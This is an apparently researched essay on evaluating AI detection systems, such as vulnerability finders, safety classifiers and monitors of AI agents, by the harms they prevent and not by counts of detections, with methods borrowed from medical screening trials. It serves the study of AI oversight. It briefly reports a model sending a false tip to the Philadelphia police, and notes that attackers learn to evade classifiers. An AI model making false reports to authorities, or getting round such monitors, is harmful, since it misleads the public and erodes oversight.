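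Writing the fix is also getting easier. Sistany cites research systems that produce plausible patches for more than 80% of the flaws in benchmark tests. "Plausible" means that a patch stops the original attack and passes the existing tests. Developers still have to find out what else the change affects, adapt it to older versions and schedule a release, and customers have to install it. Sistany argues that these steps take most of the effort, but knows of no published breakdown that would prove it.

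Linux developers' work has shifted from writing fixes to reviewing them. In August, TechRadar's *Linus Torvalds says 'huge' Linux kernel updates are now the status quo* (2026) described AI tools that found bugs in the kernel while people still wrote the fixes. By November, AI-generated patches were common enough to overload reviewers. Slashdot reports that Lorenzo Stoakes, an engineer at the chip designer Arm, stopped reviewing most code outside the areas he maintains. He said that AI was part of the reason, and that AI-generated patches had gone from a weekly occurrence to half of what he saw in review.

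It is hard to say how many of the kernel's fixes AI wrote. Torvalds said that "various AI fixes" drove much of a large update in November, a phrase that could include human fixes for bugs that AI found. Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Says AI-Assisted Linux Kernel Fixes Are Becoming the Norm* (2026) notes that he did not say which patches came from AI. Posch's *Linux Kernel Drops AI Tag Requirement, Uses Meta AI For Code Reviews* (2026) reports that the project had also dropped its requirement to tag AI-assisted code.

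Some of the fixes are barely worth making. In a message from May that Thorsten Leemhuis reposted, Torvalds called many of them "simply so irrelevant" that they should wait for the next release, and said he was not convinced that making so many changes so late was worth it. However, the bpf team says it now fixes bugs faster than new reports arrive, which suggests that developers can sometimes keep up.

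Outside Linux, the evidence varies with the stage researchers measure. Mosk found that software makers with access to Mythos fixed reported flaws as quickly as before, and that Linux distributions still typically passed the fixes on within a day. But these figures leave out undisclosed flaws, and Anthropic's partners had thousands of those. Organisations seem to do much worse at installing fixes. Sistany cites Verizon's finding that organisations fully fixed 26% of the flaws on CISA's list of known exploited vulnerabilities in 2025, down from 38% in 2024, while the median time to a full fix rose from 32 days to 43. Those figures predate Mythos, so the large number of patches that came later cannot explain them.

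Cheap fixes weaken the claim that extra detections do harm, but the number of detections is still a poor measure of a tool's value. If each fix in the example cost $100 instead of $1,000, tool A would have a net benefit of $400,000 and tool B $980,000. The company might well run both, but tool B would still be better, even though counting flaws would still put tool A first. Even if fixes were free, tool B would prevent twice as many attacks. The work of acting on detections matters most for monitoring systems, because a person usually has to spend time on each alert.

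### What else a detection is worth

Detecting a problem that would never have caused harm can still be useful, because it may teach developers about a whole class of fault. Catanzaro (2026), in *The Era of Software Quality, or the Era of Ostriches?*, says that AI scanning gives developers of GNOME, a desktop for Linux, their first realistic chance to greatly improve general quality. Catanzaro also admits that the reports often exaggerate the danger and can overwhelm volunteers. Sistany recommends going further for new code, with mathematical proofs that rule out an entire category of bug. Such proofs would not catch a design mistake that developers had also written into the specification.

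Developers do not learn in proportion to the number of flaws detected. The first few examples of a coding mistake may lead them to change how they write that kind of code, but the next 900 add little. They could learn more from 50 flaws of 20 kinds than from 1,000 flaws of one kind. Anthropic's false tip to the Philadelphia police was a single, apparently harmless incident, but it revealed a tendency that the company could then try to train out of its models.

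Detection also makes companies accountable, because a company that has recorded a flaw can no longer say it didn't know about it. Sistany notes that a documented flaw the company decided not to fix is unusually good evidence in a product-liability case. But if knowing about flaws creates legal duties, companies have a reason to stop looking for them. Penalising a company for each flaw it finds would therefore be as misguided as rewarding it for each one.

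Deterrence can reduce the number of detections when it works, but it may also move people elsewhere instead of stopping them. Mosk found that outside researchers who had worked only on the Glasswing firms' code reported 57% fewer flaws there after the launch, and about two and a half times as many in the code of other firms outside China. Part of the fall may continue an earlier trend. Mosk thinks the other firms benefited because honest researchers were now searching their code. Criminals might also move to other firms' code, in which case protecting one company would harm another.

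These benefits are a good reason to keep looking for problems, but a count of detections does not measure any of them. Weighting detections by severity is an obvious improvement, though Mosk's results suggest it may not be enough. Disclosures of high-impact flaws rose about two and a half times relative to the Chinese firms, and a public scoring system rated the additional flaws about as likely to be attacked as earlier ones. A severity-weighted count would have risen steeply while the number of exploited flaws stayed level. Prompt fixes may have prevented some attacks, but the weighted count could not have shown whether they did.

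### Harms too rare to wait for

Suppose a catastrophe has a 1% chance of happening each year, and a detection system would cut that to 0.5%. Over ten years, the chance of seeing no catastrophe is 90% without the system and 95% with it. Ten years without a catastrophe would therefore be almost no evidence that the system worked, and nobody would accept a catastrophe in order to find out that it didn't.

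A company can reasonably accept a huge number of harmless detections to prevent a catastrophe, but it still has to choose the right system. Suppose one safety classifier correctly blocks 10,000 forbidden biology questions a month, nearly all from students, but misses most requests from people capable of making a weapon. Another blocks only 500 questions, including almost all of the dangerous ones. Counting correct blocks would favour the first classifier, and the company might not discover its mistake until a disaster. The argument against counting detections therefore still applies when the risk is catastrophic. If anything, it is more important, because the company can't wait for outcomes and will have no steady record of them to expose a bad choice. It needs other evidence, such as staged attacks.

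### Which of the four errors transfer

Reliance on surrogate endpoints transfers fully, because flags are a stand-in for harm whether the system reads mammograms, source code or chatbot conversations.

Lead-time bias also applies fully wherever people judge a system by how early it warns. *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut* (2026) proves that a model can predict a medical event perfectly and arbitrarily far ahead, yet issue every alert after clinicians have recognised the problem. Many of Epic's sepsis alerts seem to have come too late in this way. This issue seldom arises with safety classifiers because a request lasts only seconds.

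Length bias partly carries over to AI. It affects periodic scans of established code, where old flaws accumulate, but not a classifier that checks every exchange. The medical assumption that slow-developing problems are milder does not apply to software.

Overdiagnosis must be defined differently for any system that faces an adversary. Detecting a software flaw counts as overdiagnosis if leaving the flaw unfixed would cause no additional harm while the software is in use, given the tools attackers will acquire and the other flaws they can still exploit. Any estimate of overdiagnosis in software should therefore state its date and its assumptions about attackers.

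## What outcome-based evaluation would require

Developers usually test a detection system on past records, in which nobody acted on its flags. *Performance metrics for intervention-triggering prediction models do not reflect an expected reduction* (Schuler, Bhardwaj and Liu, 2020) concludes that, without strong assumptions, such a test gives at best an upper limit on how much harm the system would prevent.

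A true positive, in their analysis, is a case in which the system would have raised an alert and the harm then occurred. An alert can prevent harm only in such cases. Let ρ be the share of the original risk that remains once someone responds to an alert. Then:

harms prevented = (1 − ρ) × true positives

If every response worked, ρ would be zero and the system would prevent every harm it predicted. Past records contain no responses, so they cannot be used to estimate ρ. They can still be used to rank two models if ρ is the same for everyone. Suppose model A has 100 true positives, model B has 80, and a response prevents half of the harms. Model A then prevents 50 harms and model B prevents 40. But if model A mostly flags patients who are too ill to save, a response might work for only 10% of its true positives. Model A would then prevent 10 harms, while model B would still prevent 40.

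Even the upper limit assumes that an alert helps only the people it flags. This assumption fails if a safety classifier deters other users or a patch leads developers to correct similar code elsewhere. The limit can also be far higher than the actual benefit. Schuler and colleagues count people who suffered the outcome, whereas tests of vulnerability finders count real flaws and tests of classifiers count broken rules, whether or not they lead to harm. In the earlier comparison of two scanning tools, tool A found 1,000 real flaws but prevented only 10 attacks.

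Systems that score the same patient every hour are harder to evaluate. A live alert in the third hour changes the patient's treatment, so the old record no longer shows what would happen from the fourth hour on. Schuler and colleagues recommend counting only each patient's first alert and treating any later harm as potentially preventable. They compared ways of counting on the Advanced Alert Monitor, which predicts when hospital patients will deteriorate. With the same model, records and alert threshold, they found 8,351 true positives when counting first alerts, 28,879 when counting every hour separately, and 904 when looking only at the fourth hour after admission.

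In a simulation, patients move randomly along a line and are harmed if they cross a threshold. An alert moves a patient back from the threshold, but it can come too late to prevent harm. The table compares true positives in past data with harms prevented in a simulated trial.

| Predicted risk that triggers an alert | True positives in past data | Harms prevented in the trial |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 702 | 606 |
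| 40% | 348 | 74 |
| 60% | 98 | 0 |
| 80% | 13 | 27 |

Raising the threshold from 20% to 40% halved the true positives but cut the prevented harms by 88%. Each arm of the trial had 1,000 patients, so chance could shift the last column by as much as 40 either way, which is how the final figure can exceed its supposed limit of 13.

### Five phases of evidence

Medical researchers have a standard sequence for moving from measuring accuracy to measuring outcomes. Pepe and colleagues proposed five phases for cancer tests in 2001, and *Translation of proteomic biomarkers into FDA approved cancer diagnostics* reports that the National Cancer Institute's early detection network adopted them. The first two columns below follow the definitions in *Cell-Free DNA Methylation as Blood-Based Biomarkers for Pancreatic Adenocarcinoma*. The last column applies the phases to AI systems by analogy.

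| Phase | Evidence for a cancer test | Comparable evidence for AI |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Exploratory | A marker differs between tumours and healthy tissue | A model turns out to be able to find flaws or recognise harmful requests |
| 2. Validation | The test separates patients with known cancer from people without it | Benchmarks of known flaws, harmful prompts or staged misconduct |
| 3. Retrospective | The test finds cancer in samples stored before diagnosis | DeepMind's kidney model, run on old hospital records |
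| 4. Prospective | The test's detections and false referrals in the population it is meant for | Scans of curl and Firefox, or a classifier's flag rate in real traffic |
| 5. Cancer control | Fewer people die of cancer when doctors use the test | The trials of sepsis alerts that counted deaths |

Most published evaluations of classifiers and of monitors for AI agents belong to phase 2. Evaluations of vulnerability finders have reached phase 4, and the comparison of firms with and without early access to Mythos is a non-randomized attempt at phase 5.

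Developers could do more phase 3 studies cheaply. They could run a vulnerability finder on a program as it stood a year before an attack and see whether it finds the flaw that attackers later used. The model's training data might describe that flaw, so the test should use only flaws that became public after training ended. Developers could also run a classifier on the stored conversations of people later convicted of fraud, or a monitor on the logs that preceded a known breach.

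Success in an early phase does not guarantee success in a later one, and hospitals have often stopped before phase 5. *Machine learning and AI research for Patient Benefit* (Vollmer, Mateen and colleagues, 2018) identified few, if any, medical AI systems that had conclusively improved patients' outcomes. *Clinical Implementation of Predictive Models Embedded within Electronic Health Record Systems* reviewed 44 studies of prediction models in use. Outcomes improved in 22 studies, did not improve in 10, and were not measured in the other 12.

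### Randomising people, projects or teams

In a randomised trial, chance decides whose alerts people see, so a difference in outcomes beyond what chance would produce must come from the alerts. Comparing groups formed by staff decisions does not support the same conclusion. *Clinical Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Based Prediction Model for Cardiac Arrest* compared patients whom staff reassessed or treated within 24 hours of an AI alert with flagged patients who received neither response in that time. Cardiac arrests occurred in 1.06% of the first group and 2.07% of the second, or about 15 and 31 people. The second group may have included patients whose hearts stopped before anyone could respond, which would make the alerts look useful even if they had no effect.

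To test a vulnerability finder, researchers could scan a random half of several hundred similar software projects and count later attacks on both halves. If projects share code, a fix made in the scanned half also protects the other half, so the comparison would understate the benefit. Attackers might also give up on the scanned projects and move to the others, which would make the benefit look too large. Finally, scanned projects might become better at noticing attacks, which would make them look less safe.

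An AI company could randomly assign accounts to a stricter or looser classifier. It could not ethically remove protection against biological weapons for half of its users, but it could run the test on marginal requests that it already considers very likely harmless. Users might invalidate the comparison by opening a second account. The company would also need some way to learn about harm outside the conversation, such as fraud complaints.

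To evaluate a monitor of AI agents, a company could randomise which alerts reach a reviewer. A reviewer who has seen some alerts may become more careful about every agent, so randomising whole teams of reviewers would be more reliable.

### Rolling a system out in random order

Companies that plan to give everyone a new system can still evaluate it by introducing it in stages. In a stepped-wedge trial, like the one of sepsis alerts in Saudi hospitals, sites start using the system at different times, in random order. *Introducing the new CONSORT extension for stepped-wedge cluster randomised trials* (Hemming, Taljaard and Grimshaw, 2019) describes a trial in which six doctors' practices in Ontario introduced an organ-donor registration scheme one by one, at two-week intervals. Such trials are easier to accept because every site eventually gets the new system.

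A staggered rollout can mislead because data with the system come from later dates, on average, than data without it. Suppose four offices switch on a monitor one at a time over five quarters. Without the monitor, successful attacts would rise steadily from 10 per office in the first quarter to 50 in the fifth, and the monitor prevents 20% of them. Offices average 20 attacks per quarter without the monitor and 32 with it, so the monitor appears to increase attacks by 60%. Comparing offices within the same quarter correctly shows a 20% reduction.

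A company could introduce a vulnerability finder department by department, or a classifier country by country. Hemming and colleagues warn that staff still waiting may pick up the new practice early, and that the intervention itself may change during the trial. Such a change is almost certain with AI, because a developer may replace the model before the last site starts. Criminals may also have learned to evade the system by then.

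Some organisers choose the order in which sites start, rather than randomising it. *How important is randomisation in a stepped wedge trial?* (Hargreaves, Prost and colleagues, 2015) discusses a study of hospital wards whose investigators decided against randomising for ethical and logistical reasons. The risk is that the keenest sites go first. In a company, those may be the teams that already have the best security.

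### Silent running

In silent running, the system processes live cases and records its alerts without showing them to anyone who could act on them. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* describes a British hospital evaluation that hid the AI's results from radiologists and reviewed them afterwards. The method shows how many alerts a system raises at the true base rate, how many are correct, and whether they come before staff suspect a problem.

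A silent trial can also expose faults that tests on past data miss. *AI as an intervention* (Joshi, Urteaga and colleagues, 2025) cites a model for detecting blocked kidneys in infants that performed worse in a silent trial because the children's ages, the mix of left and right kidneys and the image format differed from the earlier data. The paper recommends running silent trials before randomised ones. *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a 2026 review, reports that hospitals still have no formal guidance on how to run silent trials.

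Silent running cannot measure benefit by itself, because nobody responds to the alerts. Comparing it with a later live period provides only weak evidence. *Systematic review and longitudinal analysis of implementing Artificial Intelligence* describes a hospital study in which a system ran silently for ten months and then, after a two-month changeover, live for ten more. Deaths fell among patients the system flagged, but also among patients it never flagged, so staff training or other changes may explain part of the improvement.

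Monitors of AI agents are well suited to running silently, provided that the most serious alerts are still reported. A new classifier can score live traffic while the old one keeps blocking. Withholding findings is harder to justify for a tool that looks for software vulnerabilities, since a secret list of unfixed flaws would be valuable to thieves. A short delay might be enough. If the tool scanned each change to a program but released its findings only after the developers' usual review, the company would learn which flaws the review catches without the tool.

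### Holdout groups

A holdout group is a random part of the population for whom a system's scores are switched off while doctors use them for everyone else. *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating* (Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues, 2022) proposes such groups to keep medical risk scores accurate. Suppose certain patients have a 50% risk of a stroke, and their high scores lead doctors to give them a treatment that cuts the risk to 10%. A model retrained on their records would rate such patients as low risk, and doctors might then stop treating them. Records from a holdout group still show how often these patients have strokes when doctors don't have the score.

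Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues' main example is a risk score for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous form of high blood pressure in pregnancy that doctors can help prevent with aspirin. Women in the holdout group would receive ordinary care without the score, so more of them would develop the condition. The researchers argue that this can still be the more ethical choice, because the alternative is an inaccurate score for everyone. Under their assumptions, a well-chosen holdout group lets total costs grow in proportion to N^(2/3), where N is the size of the population. A population eight times as large would have four times the total cost, or half as much per person.

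Researchers could measure how much harm the system prevents by comparing outcomes when detected problems are left alone with outcomes when they are acted on. For example, an AI company could leave a small random share of borderline requests unblocked. A software project could leave some minor flaws unfixed, but an attacker who obtained the list of flaws would compromise both the study and the project's security.

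Projects with a backlog of reports, such as curl, could run a randomized comparison without delaying any work for research, because some reports have to wait anyway. The team would choose at random which of several equally urgent reports to handle first, and the waiting reports would serve as a temporary holdout group. This method measures only the benefit of acting sooner, and it would miss rare attacks unless many projects pooled their results.

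### Natural experiments

Without randomisation, researchers can look for differences in timing or access that have little to do with risk. The study of early access to Mythos compared firms in this way, and the Wisconsin study compared students just above and just below a cut-off. A classifier's threshold would allow the same comparison, if the company could learn what happened to users on both sides of it. Researchers could also use an outage that switches off a monitor for a few hours, unless the same fault also causes the harm.

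Organisations often adopt a detection system because something has gone wrong, which makes before-and-after comparisons unreliable. *Investigating the association of alerts from a national mortality surveillance system* studied 172 warnings sent to English hospital trusts with unexpectedly high death counts. Deaths rose in the year before a warning and fell directly afterwards. Some of that fall would probably have happened anyway, because an unusually bad period is partly bad luck. Similarly, a company that buys a monitor after its worst year of breaches will probably see fewer breaches afterwards, even if the monitor has no effect.

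Statistical methods can sometimes substitute for an experiment. *Prediction Under Interventions* (Keogh and Van Geloven, 2024) shows how to use ordinary medical records to check predictions of what would happen under a particular treatment. Such methods depend on the records containing whatever influenced both the treatment and the outcome. This condition is hard to meet in computer security because attackers hide much of what influences their choices.

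### How many cases a trial needs

Hickey, Grant and colleagues (2018), in *Statistical primer*, give a formula for the number of cases in each group:

n = [1.96 × √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.842 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the rates expected in the two groups, and p̄ is their average. The constants give the trial an 80% chance of detecting a real difference (its power) and a 5% chance of finding a difference when there is none.

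| Change to detect | Cases needed in each group |
|---|---|
| Detections rise from 5% to 6% | 8,160 |
| Harm falls from 0.5% to 0.4% | 70,300 |
| Harm falls from 0.05% to 0.04% | 706,000 |

All three are relative changes of one fifth. A trial with 8,160 cases in each group could show that a system finds more problems, but it would have only about a 16% chance of detecting the fall in harm from 0.5% to 0.4%. A result of "no significant difference" would therefore be weak evidence about whether the system worked.

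A trial's ability to detect an effect depends more on the number of harms it records than on the number of cases. The trials in the last two rows would each record about 630 harms in total, although one is ten times as large as the other. Detecting a halving of a rare harm takes about 70 recorded harms. A company that expects three serious breaches a year therefore cannot run such a trial alone, however many computers it monitors.

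Real trials usually need more cases than the formula gives. In a heart-surgery trial that Hickey and colleagues describe, 16.4% of patients assigned to one operation did not receive it. If a fifth of teams ignored a monitor's alerts, a 20% reduction in harm would shrink to 16%, and the trial would need about 112,000 cases per group instead of 70,300.

Randomising whole organisations requires an even larger sample, because computers in the same organisation tend to suffer the same attacks. The usual correction multiplies the sample size by 1 + (m − 1)c, where m is the number of computers per organisation and c measures how alike they are. With 1,000 computers per organisation and a c of only 0.01, the sample grows elevenfold, to about 770 organisations in each group.

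Time is the other constraint, because developers may replace a system before the trial ends. In an abstract in *Methods for Evaluation of medical prediction Models, Tests And Biomarkers (MEMTAB) 2020*, Taylor-Phillips and colleagues propose a framework for judging changes to a screening test in an established programme.

Researchers comparing two AI models could follow up fewer cases by running both models on every case and randomising only those on which they disagree, because the choice of model makes no difference to the rest. Suppose the models disagree on 5% of cases, and following the new one cuts the rate of harm in those cases from 6% to 4%. Harm across all cases then falls by 0.1 percentage points, as in the second row of the table. Researchers would need to run both models on about 75,000 cases but follow up only about 3,700, compared with 140,600 in the full trial.

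### When harms are too rare to count

One option is to use a surrogate endpoint that passes a test such as Prentice's. Validating a surrogate can be hard. In medicine, *Late-Stage Outcomes as Surrogates for Mortality in Cancer Screening Trials* reports no consensus on whether or how to use late-stage cancer to predict deaths. A surrogate for evaluating AI systems also has to remain valid when developers replace the model.

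A trial can also count near misses, which are more common than harms and closer to harm than flags are. Examples include an intruder who reached customer records but copied nothing, and the false tip that the Philadelphia police's spam filter stopped. If near misses affect 5% of cases and a system cuts them to 4%, a trial needs about 6,700 cases per group to detect the difference. Using near misses in place of harms assumes that both have the same causes. But a monitor might stop clumsy intruders, who account for most near misses, and miss the skilled ones who do most of the damage. Staff may also report more near misses once someone starts counting them.

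Net benefit is a way to weigh missed harm against needless action. Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019), in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, explain it with the example of prostate biopsies. A doctor who would do at most ten biopsies to find one dangerous cancer will order one when the risk is at least 10%. The odds at that threshold are 1 to 9, so the doctor is treating a missed cancer as nine times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy. With p as the threshold and n as the number of people:

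net benefit = [true positives − false positives × p / (1 − p)] / n

In their example, 10 of every 100 men have a dangerous cancer, and a test flags 4 of those 10 and 9 of the other 90. At a threshold of 10%, the test's net benefit is 4 − 9/9, or 3 per 100 men, while the net benefit of a biopsy for everyone is 10 − 90/9, or zero. At a threshold of 5%, 19 unnecessary biopsies offset the benefit of finding one dangerous cancer. The net benefit is then 3.5 for the test and 5.3 for a biopsy for everyone, so a doctor with this more cautious threshold should skip the test and biopsy everyone. Finding a low-grade cancer adds nothing to the net benefit because the calculation treats it as overdiagnosis.

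The same method could compare two monitors of AI agents. Suppose monitor A catches 90 harmful runs and raises 30,000 false alarms, while monitor B catches 70 and raises 4,000. If a missed harm is as bad as 200 needless investigations, monitor A scores 90 − 150, or −60, and monitor B scores 70 − 20, or 50. Monitor A is better only if a missed harm is worse than 1,300 needless investigations. People may disagree about the right ratio, but the method makes that disagreement explicit.

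*Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024) reviews 32 measures and counts net benefit, or a similar measure, among the few that are essential to report. Models with similar accuracy can differ in clinical usefulness. *Expected clinical utility of automatable prediction models* compares two models for identifying patients who need palliative care. Their scores for ranking patients by risk were 0.80 and 0.79, but under the study's assumptions only one was better than usual care.

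Net benefit doesn't measure whether the response works, so the user has to account for that when choosing the threshold. *Method for evaluating prediction models that apply the results of randomized trials* (Vickers, Kattan and Sargent, 2007) uses trial data instead of an assumption about how well the response works. It calculates net benefit as the fall in the rate of harm minus the product of T and the share of people treated, where T is the smallest reduction in risk for which a patient would accept treatment.

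They illustrate it with an imaginary group of 1,000 cancer patients, of whom 400 would die without chemotherapy and 350 would die if everyone received it. If doctors followed a model that recommends chemotherapy for 650 of them, 355 would die. If T is 5%, treating everyone scores 5% − 5%, or zero, and following the model scores 4.5% − 3.25%, or 1.25%. The model is better despite the five extra deaths, because 350 people avoid a treatment whose burden patients take seriously. Software companies could use the same formula for attacks and patches, but only after a trial had measured how many attacks the patches prevent.

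Simulated attacks make rare harms common enough to study. A company could hire testers to attack a copy of its network, switch the monitor on for a random half of the attempts, and score each attempt by the records stolen or the hours of service lost. If the testers succeed 60% of the time without the monitor and 30% with it, 42 attempts with the monitor and 42 without would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Defenders should not know when an attack is coming, or they will respond faster than usual.

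Such a test measures how much damage an attack does once someone attempts it. To estimate the harm prevented in a year, evaluators also need the number of real attempts, which is largely guesswork for catastrophic attacks. The testers must also resemble real attackers in skill and persistence, and they need time to adapt to the system. A test in which they try each method only once would overestimate any defence that fails on the second attempt.

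### The records that evaluators need

All these methods depend on records that many organisations do not keep:

- every flag, with its time, its score and the version of the system that raised it
- what people did about the flag and when, including nothing
- the cost of that action in staff time, outages and wrongly blocked users
- what happened later, for flagged and unflagged cases alike, over the same length of time
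- harms that the system never flagged, from an independent source such as police reports, insurance claims or victims

Evaluators need the record of actions because predictions look less accurate when help prevents the predicted problems, as in the dropout example. *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* reproduced this effect in a simulation where doctors acted on a medical model's warnings.

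The people who judge outcomes should not know what the system flagged. *Verification of the cause of death in the trial of early detection* notes that reviewers in two breast-screening trials considered a cancer's stage when deciding whether it had caused a death. Screening changes the stage at diagnosis, so this could have favoured screening even though the reviewers did not know which women had been screened. Similarly, an investigator who decides whether an intrusion caused a loss should not rely on the monitor's severity rating.

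Medicine has the most developed proposals for collecting such data. Under the US Food and Drug Administration's principles for machine learning, developers should monitor how models perform after release. Joshi and colleagues think this is not enough and want monitoring to measure the system's effect on patients, including when manufacturers plan updates. They also call for new reporting guidelines and rules for systems already on the market. None of these recommendations is legally binding. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* found little direct evidence of how organisations monitor or retire models in practice.

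AI companies would find a similar requirement hardest to meet for harms their systems never flagged, because a company may never hear of them. A regulator could collect reports of fraud, breaches and injuries and ask companies to search their logs for signs of the people or agents involved. Such searches would expose private conversations, so the regulator would have to restrict them to serious harms and let an independent body carry them out.
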